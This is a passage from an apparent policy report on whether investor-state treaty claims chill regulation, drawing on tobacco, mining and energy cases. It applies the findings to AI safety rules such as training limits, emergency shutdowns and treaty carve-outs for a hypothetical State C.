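Governments often abandon bills because of elections, costs, lobbying or a change of mind. To prove regulatory chill, a researcher has to show that a government would have passed the rule if it had not feared a claim. Kelsey points out that a government that was never keen on a policy may welcome legal risk as an excuse to drop it.

Neither side has much reason to publicize a successful threat, because it would make the government look weak and the company look like a bully. The notice that Coupang's shareholders sent to Korea became public, but an investor can make the same threat in a private meeting.

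The published examples are also unlikely to be typical. Berge and Berger note in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (2019) that researchers often seem to choose cases because chill appears to have happened. A ministry that gets a threatening letter and doesn't change its plans is less likely to be studied.

The best evidence of regulatory chill is a document from before the decision in which officials give a possible investor claim as their reason for dropping or weakening a rule. Interviews also help, although people may misremember or justify themselves. Researchers can also compare the country with a similar one that went ahead with its rule, or compare the rule with similar rules that no investor challenged.

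#### Uber in Colombia

Timing alone is weak evidence of regulatory chill, as Uber's dispute with Colombia shows. In December 2019 Colombia's competition authority ordered Uber to stop its ride-hailing service, in an unfair competition case brought by a company that served the taxi industry. Uber notified the government of a possible claim under the US–Colombia trade agreement. Uber left the country at the end of January 2020 and returned within weeks with a new model, in which passengers formally rented a car with a driver. An appeals court in Bogotá revoked the order in June 2020.

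No public evidence, such as a message from a ministry, shows that the treaty notice reached the judges and affected their ruling. The court's stated reason was that the other company had sued too late, and Uber could have won on that ground without any treaty. The appeal was about Colombian competition law, and appeals courts regularly overturn decisions.

### New Zealand's delay on plain packaging

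In the best-documented example of regulatory chill, New Zealand waited while Australia defended its tobacco packaging law. Australia took about two and a half years from announcing its law to enforcing it. New Zealand's almost identical law took seven years, from March 2011, when the government said it would consider one, to March 2018, when the law took effect.

Kelsey traces the delay through cabinet papers. In February 2013 the cabinet agreed to introduce a bill. The cabinet paper acknowledged the risk of legal proceedings and suggested delaying the law if the cases against Australia were still unresolved. The next day the prime minister said the law might not proceed if Australia lost. In December a cabinet committee approved the bill but noted that its timing should take account of the case against Australia at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

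The health committee of New Zealand's parliament reported on the tobacco plain packaging bill in August 2014. Parliament resumed work on the bill in June 2016, six months after Philip Morris lost its treaty claim against Australia. The government adopted the detailed regulations in June 2017, a month after news leaked that Australia had won at the WTO.

Tobacco companies had encouraged this caution. British American Tobacco told the government that plain packaging would entitle companies in its group to an award requiring New Zealand to repeal the law, pay substantial compensation, or both. This overstated the likely remedy, because tribunals usually award only money. New Zealand's only active bilateral investment treaty, with Hong Kong, also preserved the country's right to protect public health.

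The documents are strong evidence that foreign litigation delayed the law, but it is less clear how much of the delay was due to investment treaties. The December 2013 minute mentions only the WTO case, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Threats and Allegations* reports that in February 2014 the prime minister put the bill on hold pending Philip Morris's treaty claim. Both cases seem to have mattered, since parliament resumed work on the bill after one case ended and the government finished the regulations after the other.

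Other factors probably contributed. The government was already hesitant in March 2011, three months before Philip Morris gave notice of its claim against Australia. Kelsey describes the government as lukewarm and also blames industry lobbying and a policy process that favors light regulation. She was not neutral, having been an expert for Māori claimants who opposed a new trade agreement partly because it allowed investors to bring claims. Even so, she concludes that these pressures delayed the law but did not stop it.

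According to South African trade officials cited in *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health*, their government, like New Zealand's, delayed its plain packaging plan. It waited about two years to see how Australia's cases ended because officials did not want to spend money on a rule they might then have to reverse. Canada had dropped a similar plan in the 1990s after tobacco companies threatened a NAFTA claim.

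### Threats over particular projects

Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999. The ban also affected foreign companies that already held contracts. Companies threatened arbitration, and the environment minister feared that Indonesia would face compensation claims it could not pay. In 2004 the government exempted 13 companies from the ban.

Berge and Berger, summarizing earlier research, consider it very plausible that the threats led Indonesia to allow the mining, although they say the exact cause is hard to establish. The minister's fears are better evidence than the timing. But the government also wanted revenue from mining. Indonesian mining contracts usually had their own arbitration clauses, so the companies might have made the same threat without an investment treaty.

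Ghana suspended mining in forest reserves in 1996 but later let a few multinational companies in, after American, Canadian and South African firms threatened claims. People who were in Ghana at the time told Tienhaara that the government was afraid that refusing the leases and going to arbitration would damage its reputation, not that it would lose. Berge and Berger note that neither Canada nor South Africa had an investment treaty in force with Ghana, although the companies might have been able to use another country's treaty.

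In an example from a rich country, Vattenfall brought a treaty claim against Germany in 2009, before the nuclear dispute, over environmental conditions on a coal power plant in Hamburg. The city then issued a more favorable permit as part of a settlement. However, Vattenfall was also suing in a German court, and that case alone could have pushed the city to compromise.

Other governments have refused to back down. The United States and Canada kept their restrictions on MTBE and lindane while defending the *Methanex* and *Chemtura* claims. El Salvador's president said he would rather pay Pacific Rim than give it a mining permit. After El Salvador defeated the company's claim, its legislature banned all metal mining in 2017, but it lifted the ban in 2024.

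### What Canadian officials told researchers

Interviews are probably the best way to find anticipatory chill, because officials may drop an idea before writing anything down. Two studies of Canada reached opposite conclusions.

Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed more than 50 people, mostly current and former officials, about environmental policy in Ontario. They concluded that ministries had changed how they made decisions because of trade and investment agreements, including the risk of investor claims. A lawyer in one ministry, who reviewed one to four proposals a year for compliance, said NAFTA's investment chapter "is the one that really bites", according to IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*.

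The reviews also gave trade officials more influence over other ministries. Kelsey reports that several interviewees suspected trade officials of inventing threats, because the officials warned of claims from industries that had never raised the issue. If so, regulatory chill can happen even when no company has mentioned a claim.

Côté's doctoral thesis, *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), found little sign of regulatory chill among Canadian federal regulators. It drew on interviews, a survey and a database of health, safety and environmental rules from 1998 to 2013. Côté reasoned that if chill were common, new rules should have become weaker or stopped appearing, and regulators should have known about the treaties. The number of new rules was growing more slowly, but the rules were becoming stricter and more comprehensive. Few regulators knew much about NAFTA's investment chapter, and they rarely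 considered trade or investment commitments. When they did, they worried more about WTO rules.

Côté also studied tobacco regulators around the world and found similarly low awareness. Countries kept adopting new controls, even in regions where governments were defending against investor claims. But regulators told her that the WTO case against Australia had influenced their decision to delay plain packaging, which fits what happened in New Zealand.

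The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Côté mainly asked the people who write rules, while Van Harten and Scott also spoke to officials who review them for trade problems. A scientist drafting a pesticide rule may never think about NAFTA, even if a trade lawyer later gets part of the draft removed. But stricter rules overall are hard to reconcile with severe chill.

The Ontario interviews do not show that treaty reviews made policy worse. Governments check proposals against their constitutions and many other laws, and a few treaty reviews a year are not a heavy burden. The prospect of a claim also did not always stop the province from acting. Ontario halted offshore wind while NAFTA was in force, which led to the *Windstream* claim against Canada.

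The risk of regulatory chill in State C depends largely on who reviews a training limit and when. Trade lawyers who see the limit only after the cabinet has approved it may suggest clearer findings or a better procedure. But if they review it at the start and treat every possible claim as a likely loss, the AI safety agency may never get to argue for it.

### Ministers on oil and gas phase-outs

Some ministers have said that possible claims affected climate policy. Denmark decided in 2020 to end oil and gas production by 2050. Its climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, later said that choosing 2030 or 2040 would have meant paying very expensive compensation. New Zealand joined an alliance of countries moving away from oil and gas in 2021, but only as an associate member. Its climate minister, James Shaw, said that full membership would have required measures against existing permits and would have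 caused problems with investor-state claims.

These statements are useful because the ministers described their own decisions. But they were defending policies that environmental groups considered too weak, so they had a reason to cite legal obstacles. Denmark might have owed compensation under its constitution even without treaties, as the High Court decided in the case over Huawei equipment.

In 2022 Tienhaara and three colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that such claims could reach $340 billion. They identified planned oil and gas projects that governments might have to cancel to limit global warming, checked which ones had treaty protection, and calculated the projects' expected future profits.

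This is an estimate of what governments might owe, not evidence that they have changed their policies. It is close to a worst case because it assumes states would have to pay investors' lost profits. Many investors never sue, and those who do often lose or recover only part of what they seek. But officials deciding whether to cancel a project will hear about the largest possible claim, which may influence them more than a careful average would.

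*Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) argues that fossil fuel companies might copy the tobacco industry and use a case against one country to delay policies in others, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* (Garcia Sanchez, 2023) examines 25 years of investment disputes and challenges the common view that treaties are effective in chilling governments' energy policies.

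### What the statistics show

#### Tobacco rules

Carolina Moehlecke compared tobacco rules that investors had challenged with related rules that had gone unchallenged. Investment disputes significantly delayed the spread of two challenged rules but had no effect on the others, according to a summary titled *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*. The delays occurred in both rich and poor countries.

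The comparison helps because a government that simply disliked tobacco control should have been slow to adopt all of the rules, not just the challenged ones. But companies tend to challenge the strictest and newest measures, which might have spread slowly anyway. The same problem could arise with a limit on AI training, because governments might hesitate to copy such an unusual policy even if no data center owner sued.

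#### Environmental rules

Berge and Berger looked for a broader effect in the 2019 version of their study. They combined data on 855 treaty cases with a UN database of environmental laws, regulations and policies in the 112 countries that investors had sued. They checked whether, between 1990 and 2017, each country issued fewer environmental rules when it had more cases pending or after it had lost one, accounting for factors such as population, income and democracy.

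They found no overall effect from either. However, in countries with exceptionally capable bureaucracies, more pending cases were associated with fewer new rules. Only seven countries had average scores in that range: Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, Germany, the United States and Belgium. In countries with weaker bureaucracies, more pending cases were associated with more new rules, which surprised the researchers.

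Their explanation for the seven is that a well-organized government notices a claim and has its lawyers check similar proposals, which takes time. A less organized government may not tell the ministry writing the next rule about the claim. The final version of the study, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), also found that cases had a more negative relationship with regulation where bureaucratic capacity was high.

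The study could easily miss some kinds of chill. It counted rules without measuring how strict they were, so a government that passed ten weak rules instead of ten strong ones would show no change. It could not include private threats. It also left out countries that no investor had sued, such as New Zealand, and did not measure whether one country reacted to a case against another. Its 133 environmental cases also included claims over cuts to renewable energy subsidies, where a government afraid of being sued might have kept a greener policy.

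#### Rules abandoned after a claim

Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined what happened to rules after investors challenged them. They could identify a specific disputed rule in 371 of 809 treaty cases filed from 1987 to 2017. By 2018, the state had repealed the rule or changed it in the investor's favor in 88 of these 371 cases, or 24 percent. It had kept the rule in 167, and the researchers could not tell what had happened in the other 116.

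States dropped the challenged rule in about 35 percent of the cases that investors won, although a losing state normally only has to pay compensation. They also dropped it in 20 of the 98 cases that they won.

The 24 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect of the claims. Many of the rules simply expired. One of these was an emergency law that Argentina passed during its economic crisis, which was the subject of 32 claims and expired in 2018. If all 32 are among the 88, the rate for the other cases is about 17 percent. Governments also change many laws that no investor has challenged, so a fair test would compare disputed rules with similar undisputed ones over the same years.

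Moehlecke and colleagues think states are more likely to give way when the company is important to international supply chains. They found that trade in parts and services used by other businesses fell after investors filed claims. Their evidence that this decline led governments to drop rules is weaker, consisting of descriptive statistics and one example.

#### Share prices

*The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations* (Maffett, Milone and Rao, 2025) used share prices to measure regulatory chill. When an investor challenged a rule affecting a whole industry, the shares of companies in that industry rose significantly. Domestic companies gained too, although most could not bring treaty claims or expect damages. The paper concludes that shareholders expected the government to regulate less. Foreign companies' investment in the host country also fell before a claim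 and rose afterward.

The effect was concentrated in developed countries, which is consistent with Berge and Berger's finding about capable bureaucracies. But share prices reflect what investors expect and are only indirect evidence of what officials did. They might also rise because the claim coincided with other good news for the industry, such as a lobbying campaign that was starting to succeed.

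The statistics suggest that claims delay some rules and may make capable governments more cautious, but have not stopped governments from regulating in general. A claim could still delay or stop a particular AI safety rule.

### Would officials hesitate over AI rules?

No public evidence shows that a government has weakened or delayed an AI safety rule because of an investment treaty. The older cases suggest when this might happen.

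#### Wealthy owners and large claims

A few very rich companies own much of the world's AI computing power. They can easily afford a treaty case, but defending one could be a serious expense for a poor country. Lightfoot and colleagues observe that technology companies generally prefer to settle disputes, but a settlement could still chill regulation by exempting a company's data centers from a new rule, and the public might never learn why.

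The possible compensation is also high. In the worked example, the training limit costs the owner $1.9 billion in present value. State C's expected payment, based on past averages for treaty cases, is only about $190 million, because the owner would probably lose or recover just part of its claim. A finance ministry that can make this calculation may decide that the limit is worth the risk, but a minister who hears only the $1.9 billion figure may reject the limit.

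Regulatory chill should be much less likely for the inspection rule, because the expected payment is small and State C can avoid most of the legal risk by changing how it inspects. The permanent shutdown power is the most vulnerable to chill, since using it on this one data center could cost State C $6.5 billion.

#### Uncertain science and the temptation to wait

Governments waited for Australia even though the harm from smoking was beyond serious doubt. The evidence for a particular limit on AI training would be weaker, so officials would have more reason to let another country go first, and if every country did this, none would test the rule.

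Waiting could be especially harmful with AI. In Berge and Berger's data, a treaty case lasted 3.8 years on average. A government that started waiting when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have been ready to act in about September 2026, when the models that first worried it would have been long out of date.

A serious accident could make officials much less cautious about investors' claims. Few ministers would leave a dangerous system running because its owner might sue. Regulatory chill is more likely to affect preparations that attract little public attention, such as passing a shutdown law before anyone needs it.

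#### Capable governments and the treaties they lack

American cloud companies are the largest group of foreign data center owners, but they often cannot bring treaty claims against the governments that seem most prone to caution. Of the seven countries that Berge and Berger identified, one is the United States itself, and none of the other six has a treaty that would let a US data center owner start a new arbitration. Owners from other countries may have better options.

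American owners can use investment treaties with Poland and Romania. They can also use one with South Korea, but its security exception should reassure Korean officials about emergency shutdowns. Regulatory chill is therefore more plausible in Poland than in Germany, at least when the owner is American.

Governments with less legal expertise may give treaties little thought when they make rules. Berge and Berger cite interviews with officials in Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan, who paid fairly little attention to treaty risks even though investors had sued all three countries several times. Such a government might show little anticipatory chill when it passes a limit on AI training, but it could easily panic and back down if an investor then brought or threatened a claim.

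### Competition for data centers

A government might also weaken an AI rule for fear that data centers would go elsewhere. Côté notes that researchers used the term "regulatory chill" for this kind of fear before they applied it to investor claims. The older idea was that countries would avoid strict environmental standards in case companies moved somewhere with weaker ones.

Governments compete intensely for data centers. Many US states offer them tax breaks, and national governments offer the largest projects land, electricity and quick permits. A company deciding where to spend $10 billion has influence even without a treaty, because it can choose another country.

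In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing mainly that it focused on the largest models and ignored risks from smaller ones, though he also mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in California. Investment treaties could hardly explain the veto, because American companies cannot use them to sue their own country.

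When a government fears both a treaty claim and the loss of investment, it is hard to tell which fear discouraged it from regulating. In Ghana, the government seems to have feared arbitration mainly because it might put off other investors. A technology company could likewise threaten both to bring a treaty claim and to cancel its next project.

The details of a weakened rule may help show whether a government feared a treaty claim or wanted to attract investment. A treaty mostly protects money that an owner has already spent, and the owner in the worked example cannot move its $4 billion site. If State C applied a training limit to new data centers but exempted existing ones, fear of a claim would be a plausible reason, although the government might also think the exemption was fair. If it offered new data centers looser rules than old ones, it would more likely be trying to attract investment.

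Comparing countries could also help show whether treaties cause regulatory chill. Ireland has many American-owned data centers but no treaty that would let their US owners start an arbitration. Poland does have such a treaty. If both governments softened similar AI rules after American companies complained, competition for investment would be the simpler explanation. If only Poland did, and its internal papers mentioned the treaty, the evidence for regulatory chill would be much stronger.

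## How states can reduce their exposure

A government can often reduce the risk of a treaty claim without giving up its AI safety rule. It is easiest to start with the rule itself, because the government can rewrite it without anyone else's agreement. New terms in a permit or contract need the data center owner's agreement, and most changes to a treaty need the other state's.

### Writing the safety rule

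State C can reduce its exposure by avoiding the kinds of measures that Quinn Emanuel, which advises investors, considers easy to challenge. The firm warns about measures that are retroactive, single out one investor, go much further than their purpose requires, break a specific promise or leave the investor's position unresolved. It distinguishes these from a non-discriminatory pause that the state supports with evidence and carries out through a fair process.

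Some governments have limited data centers in ways that mostly spare existing ones. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new grid connections around Dublin in 2021. It effectively lifted the ban in December 2025, but new data centers must have their own generators or batteries and, within six years, get 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Illinois announced in February 2026 that it would suspend tax incentives for new data centers from July. An AI safety rule can't always spare existing sites, because the danger may come from them.

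State C should write down its reasons before it acts, including the milder measures it considered and why it rejected them. It should also go no further than those reasons justify. McLaughlin gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. Regulators may need to see the software that controlled the car, but they would struggle to justify putting the algorithms of every self-driving car in a public register.

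### Redesigning the shutdown order

Suppose State C's first draft is a single sentence from a minister ordering the foreign-owned data center to close immediately and permanently "in the interest of AI safety". The owner would lose $6.5 billion, net of what it receives for its chips. The table adds one change to this draft at a time, from top to bottom, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates.

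| Change to the order | Claim it mainly weakens | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A general law sets the same test for every data center | Discrimination | $6.5 billion |
| The AI safety agency publishes its evidence and explains why milder measures would fail | Arbitrary treatment | $6.5 billion |
| The owner sees a draft and has 30 days to respond | Lack of due process | $6.5 billion |
| The order bans large training runs but allows other work | Indirect expropriation | $1.9 billion |
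| The ban starts after 12 months | Unfair treatment through sudden change | $1.4 billion |
| The agency must review the ban two years after it starts | Unfair treatment through indefinite delay | $0.9 billion if the agency then lifts the ban |

The general law, the published evidence and the hearing cost little and make it less likely that State C will have to compensate the owner, though they don't reduce the owner's loss. The evidence would also support a defense under a security or health exception.

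Letting the owner use its chips for other work saves far more money than any other change, but it is only suitable when the danger comes from training. If the finished models are dangerous to run, State C would also have to ban running them, though it could perhaps still allow ordinary cloud computing.

Developers could rush to finish their largest runs during the 12 months' notice, which might make the year before the ban the most dangerous one. State C could reduce this risk by immediately banning any run larger than those already completed, while giving owners the full year to wind down the rest.

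The review also needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the ban lapsed, dangerous training could restart just because the agency was short of staff. It would be safer to keep the ban in place and let the owner ask a court to order a decision. That would also help State C avoid the kind of indecision that led Canada to lose the first *Windstream* case.

### Emergencies

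If a model in the data center is attacking hospitals, State C can't wait 12 months, or even 30 days, to shut it down. But it can tell owners long in advance that it has the power to order an emergency shutdown. An owner that builds after State C passes an emergency shutdown law will struggle to argue that it never expected such an order. An owner that built earlier has a better argument, but would at least know who can issue an order and how to challenge it.

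The law could require officials to produce more evidence for longer closures. A senior official could stop the machines for 72 hours by signing a short statement of the danger. A closure of that length would cost the owner about $25 million. The agency would have to hear from the owner before extending the closure to 30 days, which would bring the total cost to about $250 million. Any longer closure would go through the ordinary procedure. If some of the evidence were secret, the agency could give the owner a summary and show the full file to a judge.

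The owner still has no hearing for three days. A tribunal is unlikely to object if the danger was real, but State C might discover afterward that it was not. State C could therefore promise to pay the owner for an emergency closure if investigators find that the owner did nothing wrong. This promise would weaken the owner's complaint that it had to bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else, though a tribunal could still decide that the payment was too small.

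Paying owners automatically might make them careless about their tenants, so State C should require proof that the owner had checked what its tenants were doing. The money should also come from the national budget, because an official whose agency would have to pay $250 million might hesitate to switch the machines off.

### Permits, contracts and waivers

Before construction starts, State C can limit what the owner is entitled to expect. The operating permit could make the site subject to AI safety law "as amended" and allow officials to inspect it, restrict training and order temporary closures. The owner would then never have held an unconditional right to train models of any size.

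If State C offers a stabilization clause to attract the owner, the clause can freeze tax rates and expressly exclude safety rules. State C also has to watch what its cities and provinces promise, because it may be responsible for their conduct under international law, as Quinn Emanuel notes. A mayor's letter assuring the owner that it can run any workload could undermine a carefully written national permit.

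State C could go further and ask the owner to waive treaty claims over AI safety measures. Tribunals disagree about whether such waivers work. The tribunal in *SGS v. Philippines* (2004) doubted that a private company could sign away rights that states normally create for a public purpose. The tribunal in *MNSS v. Montenegro* (2016) thought an investor could waive such rights if it did so explicitly and freely.

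Vague wording in a contract is unlikely to waive an investor's right to treaty arbitration. In *Aguas del Tunari v. Bolivia* (2005), a water company's contract recognized the authority of Bolivian courts and regulators, but the tribunal refused to read this as a waiver.

A waiver should name the treaty rights it covers. The local company's signature might not bind its shareholders, so State C should also get signatures from the holding company in State B, the parent in State A and any lender that might have its own claim. It should require future buyers to sign too. A waiver limited to inspections, training limits and emergency shutdowns would be easier to defend than one that also covered discrimination or outright seizure. State C should offer something in return, such as cheap land. If it refused all permits unless the owner signed, the owner could argue that it had not agreed freely.

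### Narrowing a treaty without ending it

#### The tobacco carve-out

The best-known attempt to exclude a type of safety rule from investor claims is the tobacco provision in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that 12 countries finished negotiating in 2015. Hirono, Gleeson and Freeman (2016), in *To what extent does a tobacco carve-out protect public health*, explain that a government can deny investors the use of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) against its tobacco control measures. It can do this even after an investor has filed a claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The definition of tobacco control also covers inspections, record-keeping and reporting, which would be important in a similar provision for AI safety rules.

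The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, but the other countries kept the tobacco carve-out in the agreement's replacement, the CPTPP. Australia and Singapore included a similar clause in their revised trade agreement, according to Tobacco Free Kids' *Types of international agreements that impact tobacco control*.

The tobacco carve-out has gaps. Governments must still treat tobacco investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation, according to an analysis published by PHCC, a New Zealand public health group. A tobacco company cannot enforce these duties itself, but its home government can bring a case against the host state. The carve-out also applies only to claims under that agreement, so a company might use an older treaty between the same countries.

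The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors free trade, says governments give tobacco its own clause, rather than writing a general exception for health and other public policies, mostly for political reasons. But a narrow carve-out also has a legal advantage, because a tribunal only has to decide whether a measure concerns tobacco, while a general exception usually requires it to decide whether the measure was necessary.

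#### Joint interpretations and narrower promises

The parties to a treaty can also tell tribunals how to interpret it. The NAFTA governments did this in 2001 with a declaration on fair treatment, which needed no new legislation and was binding on tribunals under NAFTA. The main weakness of this method is that tribunals are more likely to resist an interpretation the further it strays from the text, especially in a case that has already started. The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal, for example, thought the 2001 declaration amended the treaty rather than interpreted it.

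State B and State C might declare, for example, that their treaty's fair treatment clause does not protect an expectation that AI rules will stay the same, and that good-faith limits on dangerous training are not expropriation. In *Eco Oro*, Canada supported Colombia's reading of the environmental exception only after the dispute had begun, and the tribunal rejected that reading. A formal interpretation issued before the dispute might have carried more weight.

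New treaties can include such limits from the start. McLaughlin notes that some now list the kinds of conduct that count as unfair, and Freshfields, a law firm, says self-judging security exceptions are becoming more common. A list that covered only abuses such as denial of justice or targeted discrimination would make it hard to bring a claim over an ordinary limit on AI training.

#### Cutting back arbitration in North America

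The agreement that replaced NAFTA cuts back investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) more drastically. Between the United States and Mexico, it removes the claims that foreign owners of data centers are most likely to bring over an AI safety rule. It keeps claims over discrimination and direct expropriation, and these claims deter protectionism.

The agreement is also unusually easy to leave. Wolters Kluwer's *The 2026 USMCA Review* explains that a withdrawal takes effect after six months and that no general clause preserves investor claims afterward, so an owner that has not yet filed could lose its right to arbitrate. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend the agreement, which will expire in 2036 unless the three governments agree to extend it.

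### Leaving a treaty

Most investment treaties contain a *survival clause*, which protects existing investments for many years after a state leaves. This can make leaving much less useful, as recent withdrawals from the Energy Charter Treaty show. That treaty might protect a foreign-owned power plant that supplies a data center, but probably not the data center's chips.

Many European countries decided that the Energy Charter Treaty was incompatible with their climate policies. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the EU and the Netherlands followed in June 2025, according to *ECT Fallout* (D'Souza, 2026). Britain also left. The Energy Charter Secretariat reports that Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden gave notice of withdrawal between March and October 2026.

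Withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty takes effect a year after notice. According to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*, investments covered on that date keep their protection for 20 more years. IISD's *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) calls this a "legal lock-in" effect. Sweden gave notice on October 6, 2026, so it could face claims over existing energy investments until October 2047.

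Italy's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on January 1, 2016, but Rockhopper was still able to bring its claim against Italy the following year.

A 20-year survival clause would outlast three generations of a data center's chips. It is unclear whether the clause would protect chips that the owner installed after State C had left the treaty. State C would argue that they were a new investment, while the owner would argue that it was maintaining the old one.

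#### Canceling the survival clause

Two states that agree to end a treaty can also agree to cancel its survival clause. This is harder in a treaty with about 50 members. IISD's *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential* proposes that the departing states leave together and make a separate agreement that the clause will not apply among them.

The EU has done something similar for claims between its members. On February 18, 2026, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed the *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (Transnational Dispute Management, 2026), which declares that the treaty's arbitration article "cannot and never could" support such claims and that its survival clause has no effect between them. The agreement took effect on June 25 for Germany and Sweden, the only two that had ratified it, according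 to the entry of the same name in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Tribunals may not accept an agreement that covers existing investments. D’Souza notes that one tribunal called the EU court's *Komstroy* ruling "entirely irrelevant" to its jurisdiction, although two ICSID tribunals sided with Spain on the issue in October 2024. An investor that bought a power plant in 2012 will say that governments cannot decide in 2026 that their offer to arbitrate never existed. An agreement that only affected future investments would be safer, but existing investments would remain protected.

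A state may also find it hard to get its treaty partner to cooperate. *The Baltic Treaty Challenge* (Teige, 2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland asked the European Commission to coordinate the end of the investment treaties that 17 EU members still have with Russia. Russia has little reason to agree to cancel any survival clauses.

Leaving a treaty also does not remove any right to arbitrate under national law. In 2023, two Norwegian investors in solar projects in Honduras filed claims for $400 million under the country's 2011 investment law, after a new electricity law led the state power company to seek lower prices. UNCTAD recommends that states coordinate their investment laws with their treaties and write clear transitional rules. State C would therefore need to check its investment law before assuming that an owner had lost the right to arbitrate.

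### A carve-out for AI safety

State B and State C could adapt the tobacco carve-out to AI. A workable version might contain the following terms:

- **Measures covered.** The carve-out covers inspections, reporting duties, training limits and shutdown orders that aim to prevent serious harm from AI systems.
- **Claims excluded.** Investors cannot arbitrate over unfair treatment or indirect expropriation. They can still bring claims over discrimination and direct expropriation, for instance if State C seizes their chips for a national laboratory.
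- **Automatic effect.** The exclusion applies even if the host state does not invoke it, so an investor gains nothing by pressing the government to hold back.
- **Disagreements.** If an investor says that the safety purpose is a pretext, officials from both states have four months to agree on an answer. The tribunal decides only if they cannot.
- **Other routes.** Investors cannot use the most-favored-nation clause to avoid the carve-out, and it applies equally to lenders and indirect owners.

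If investors keep the discrimination claim, the owner of the only very large data center in State C could still argue that a training limit targets foreigners. But State B would have little reason to agree to remove that claim too, because State C could then close a foreign data center and hand its customers to a local company.

#### A clause in an international AI agreement

Amending treaties one at a time would take years. If 30 countries joined an AI agreement, up to 435 pairs of them could have investment treaties with each other. The agreement could change all of these treaties at once, as a 2017 convention on tax avoidance changed many bilateral tax treaties.

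Members of the AI agreement could bar investors from one member state from bringing claims against another member state over measures that the agreement requires or specifically permits. The clause should state that it overrides existing investment treaties, including their survival clauses, and that no compensation is due under them. It should also require members to bar such claims under their investment laws. In return, each member could promise owners a quick appeal to an independent court and payment for any equipment it confiscates.

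The clause could not bind investors from countries that had not joined, which would include the holding company if State B stayed out. The members would then have to persuade State B to join, or renegotiate their treaties with it to deny protection to companies whose real owners are in member states.

Climate policy shows why negotiators should consider investor claims early. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no clause on them. Eleven years later, the Asser Institute's *Ending ISDS to deliver the transition away from fossil fuels* (2026) announced a panel of officials and campaigners at that year's UN climate conference to discuss how governments could end such claims over fossil fuels.

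### McLaughlin's proposals

McLaughlin would keep the investment treaty system but change how it handles AI. He thinks treaties should focus on preventing protectionism, and he recommends wording them more precisely. He also points to the EU's plan for a permanent investment court with an appeals body, whose judges could not also work as lawyers in other cases. An appeals body could resolve contradictions like those between the Spanish solar awards.

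McLaughlin also wants treaties to refer to international principles for AI, such as the OECD's 2019 principles, which include safety, transparency and accountability, and similar guidelines from an EU expert group. These would help State C show that AI safety is a legitimate aim, but they would not help much in a dispute over whether 25,000 chips was a sensible threshold. McLaughlin warns that they are too vague to settle detailed questions, and that they may neglect the interests of other countries because mostly Western and developed countries wrote them.

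His most practical proposal is to improve the evidence that arbitrators hear. He suggests that tribunals ask the experts on each side to write a joint report or question them together, and that treaties expressly allow outside groups to submit written arguments. In a case about State C's training limit, a joint report could at least establish which facts about the danger both sides accept. Better evidence would make the outcome less arbitrary but not make the case cheaper, so it would do little for a government that fears being sued at all.

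### The investors' case for protection

Investors argue that treaties solve a problem that arises once a data center is built. Before the owner builds, State C has to compete for the owner's $10 billion. Afterward, the owner can't move the site, so State C can raise taxes or change the rules with much less fear of losing the investment. If owners expect this, they will demand higher returns or invest elsewhere. For example, if the lack of a treaty led investors to require a return of 11 percent instead of 10, the data center's remaining four years of income would be worth $9.3 billion instead of $9.5 billion. State C might have to offer about $200 million in tax breaks to make up the difference.

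Treaties can also restrain abuse by states. Quinn Emanuel cites a case in which a tribunal held Uruguay liable after the state interfered with a company's access to financing and organized a public campaign to discredit its managers. A local court might be reluctant to rule against its own government in such a case. BIICL's *Evolving standards of investment protection*, which defends the system, adds that states win more often than investors do.

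Weakening treaties might backfire if investors seek stronger protection in contracts. D'Souza reports that energy investors are relying more on stabilization and arbitration clauses in their contracts as they lose protection under the Energy Charter Treaty. A data center owner without a treaty might likewise insist on a contract that freezes all the rules for 20 years, which would restrict State C far more than a treaty's ordinary promise of fair treatment.

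#### Do treaties attract investment?

Researchers have studied for decades whether investment treaties increase foreign investment, with conflicting results. Countries often sign treaties when they are becoming more open to foreign business in other ways, so it is hard to tell what caused any increase. In 2021 the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of 74 studies and concluded that the average effect was close to zero.

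Some technology companies build data centers in countries that have no investment treaty with their home state. Microsoft is investing $15.2 billion in the UAE, according to Quinn Emanuel, and Google chose India for its Visakhapatnam hub, although neither country has an investment treaty with the United States. But these companies may have contracts with the host government or hold their investments through a third country that does have a treaty, and they can ask Washington for help. A pension fund that lends money to a smaller data center company may care more about having a treaty.

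#### Do particular clauses reduce claims?

Tarald Berge found in 2020 that investors brought more claims under treaties with stronger protections, while more flexible or precise wording made no significant difference. In later work on more than 2,000 treaties, however, stronger protections did not explain the number of claims. Claims were more common under treaties whose procedures for starting a case resembled those in the US model.

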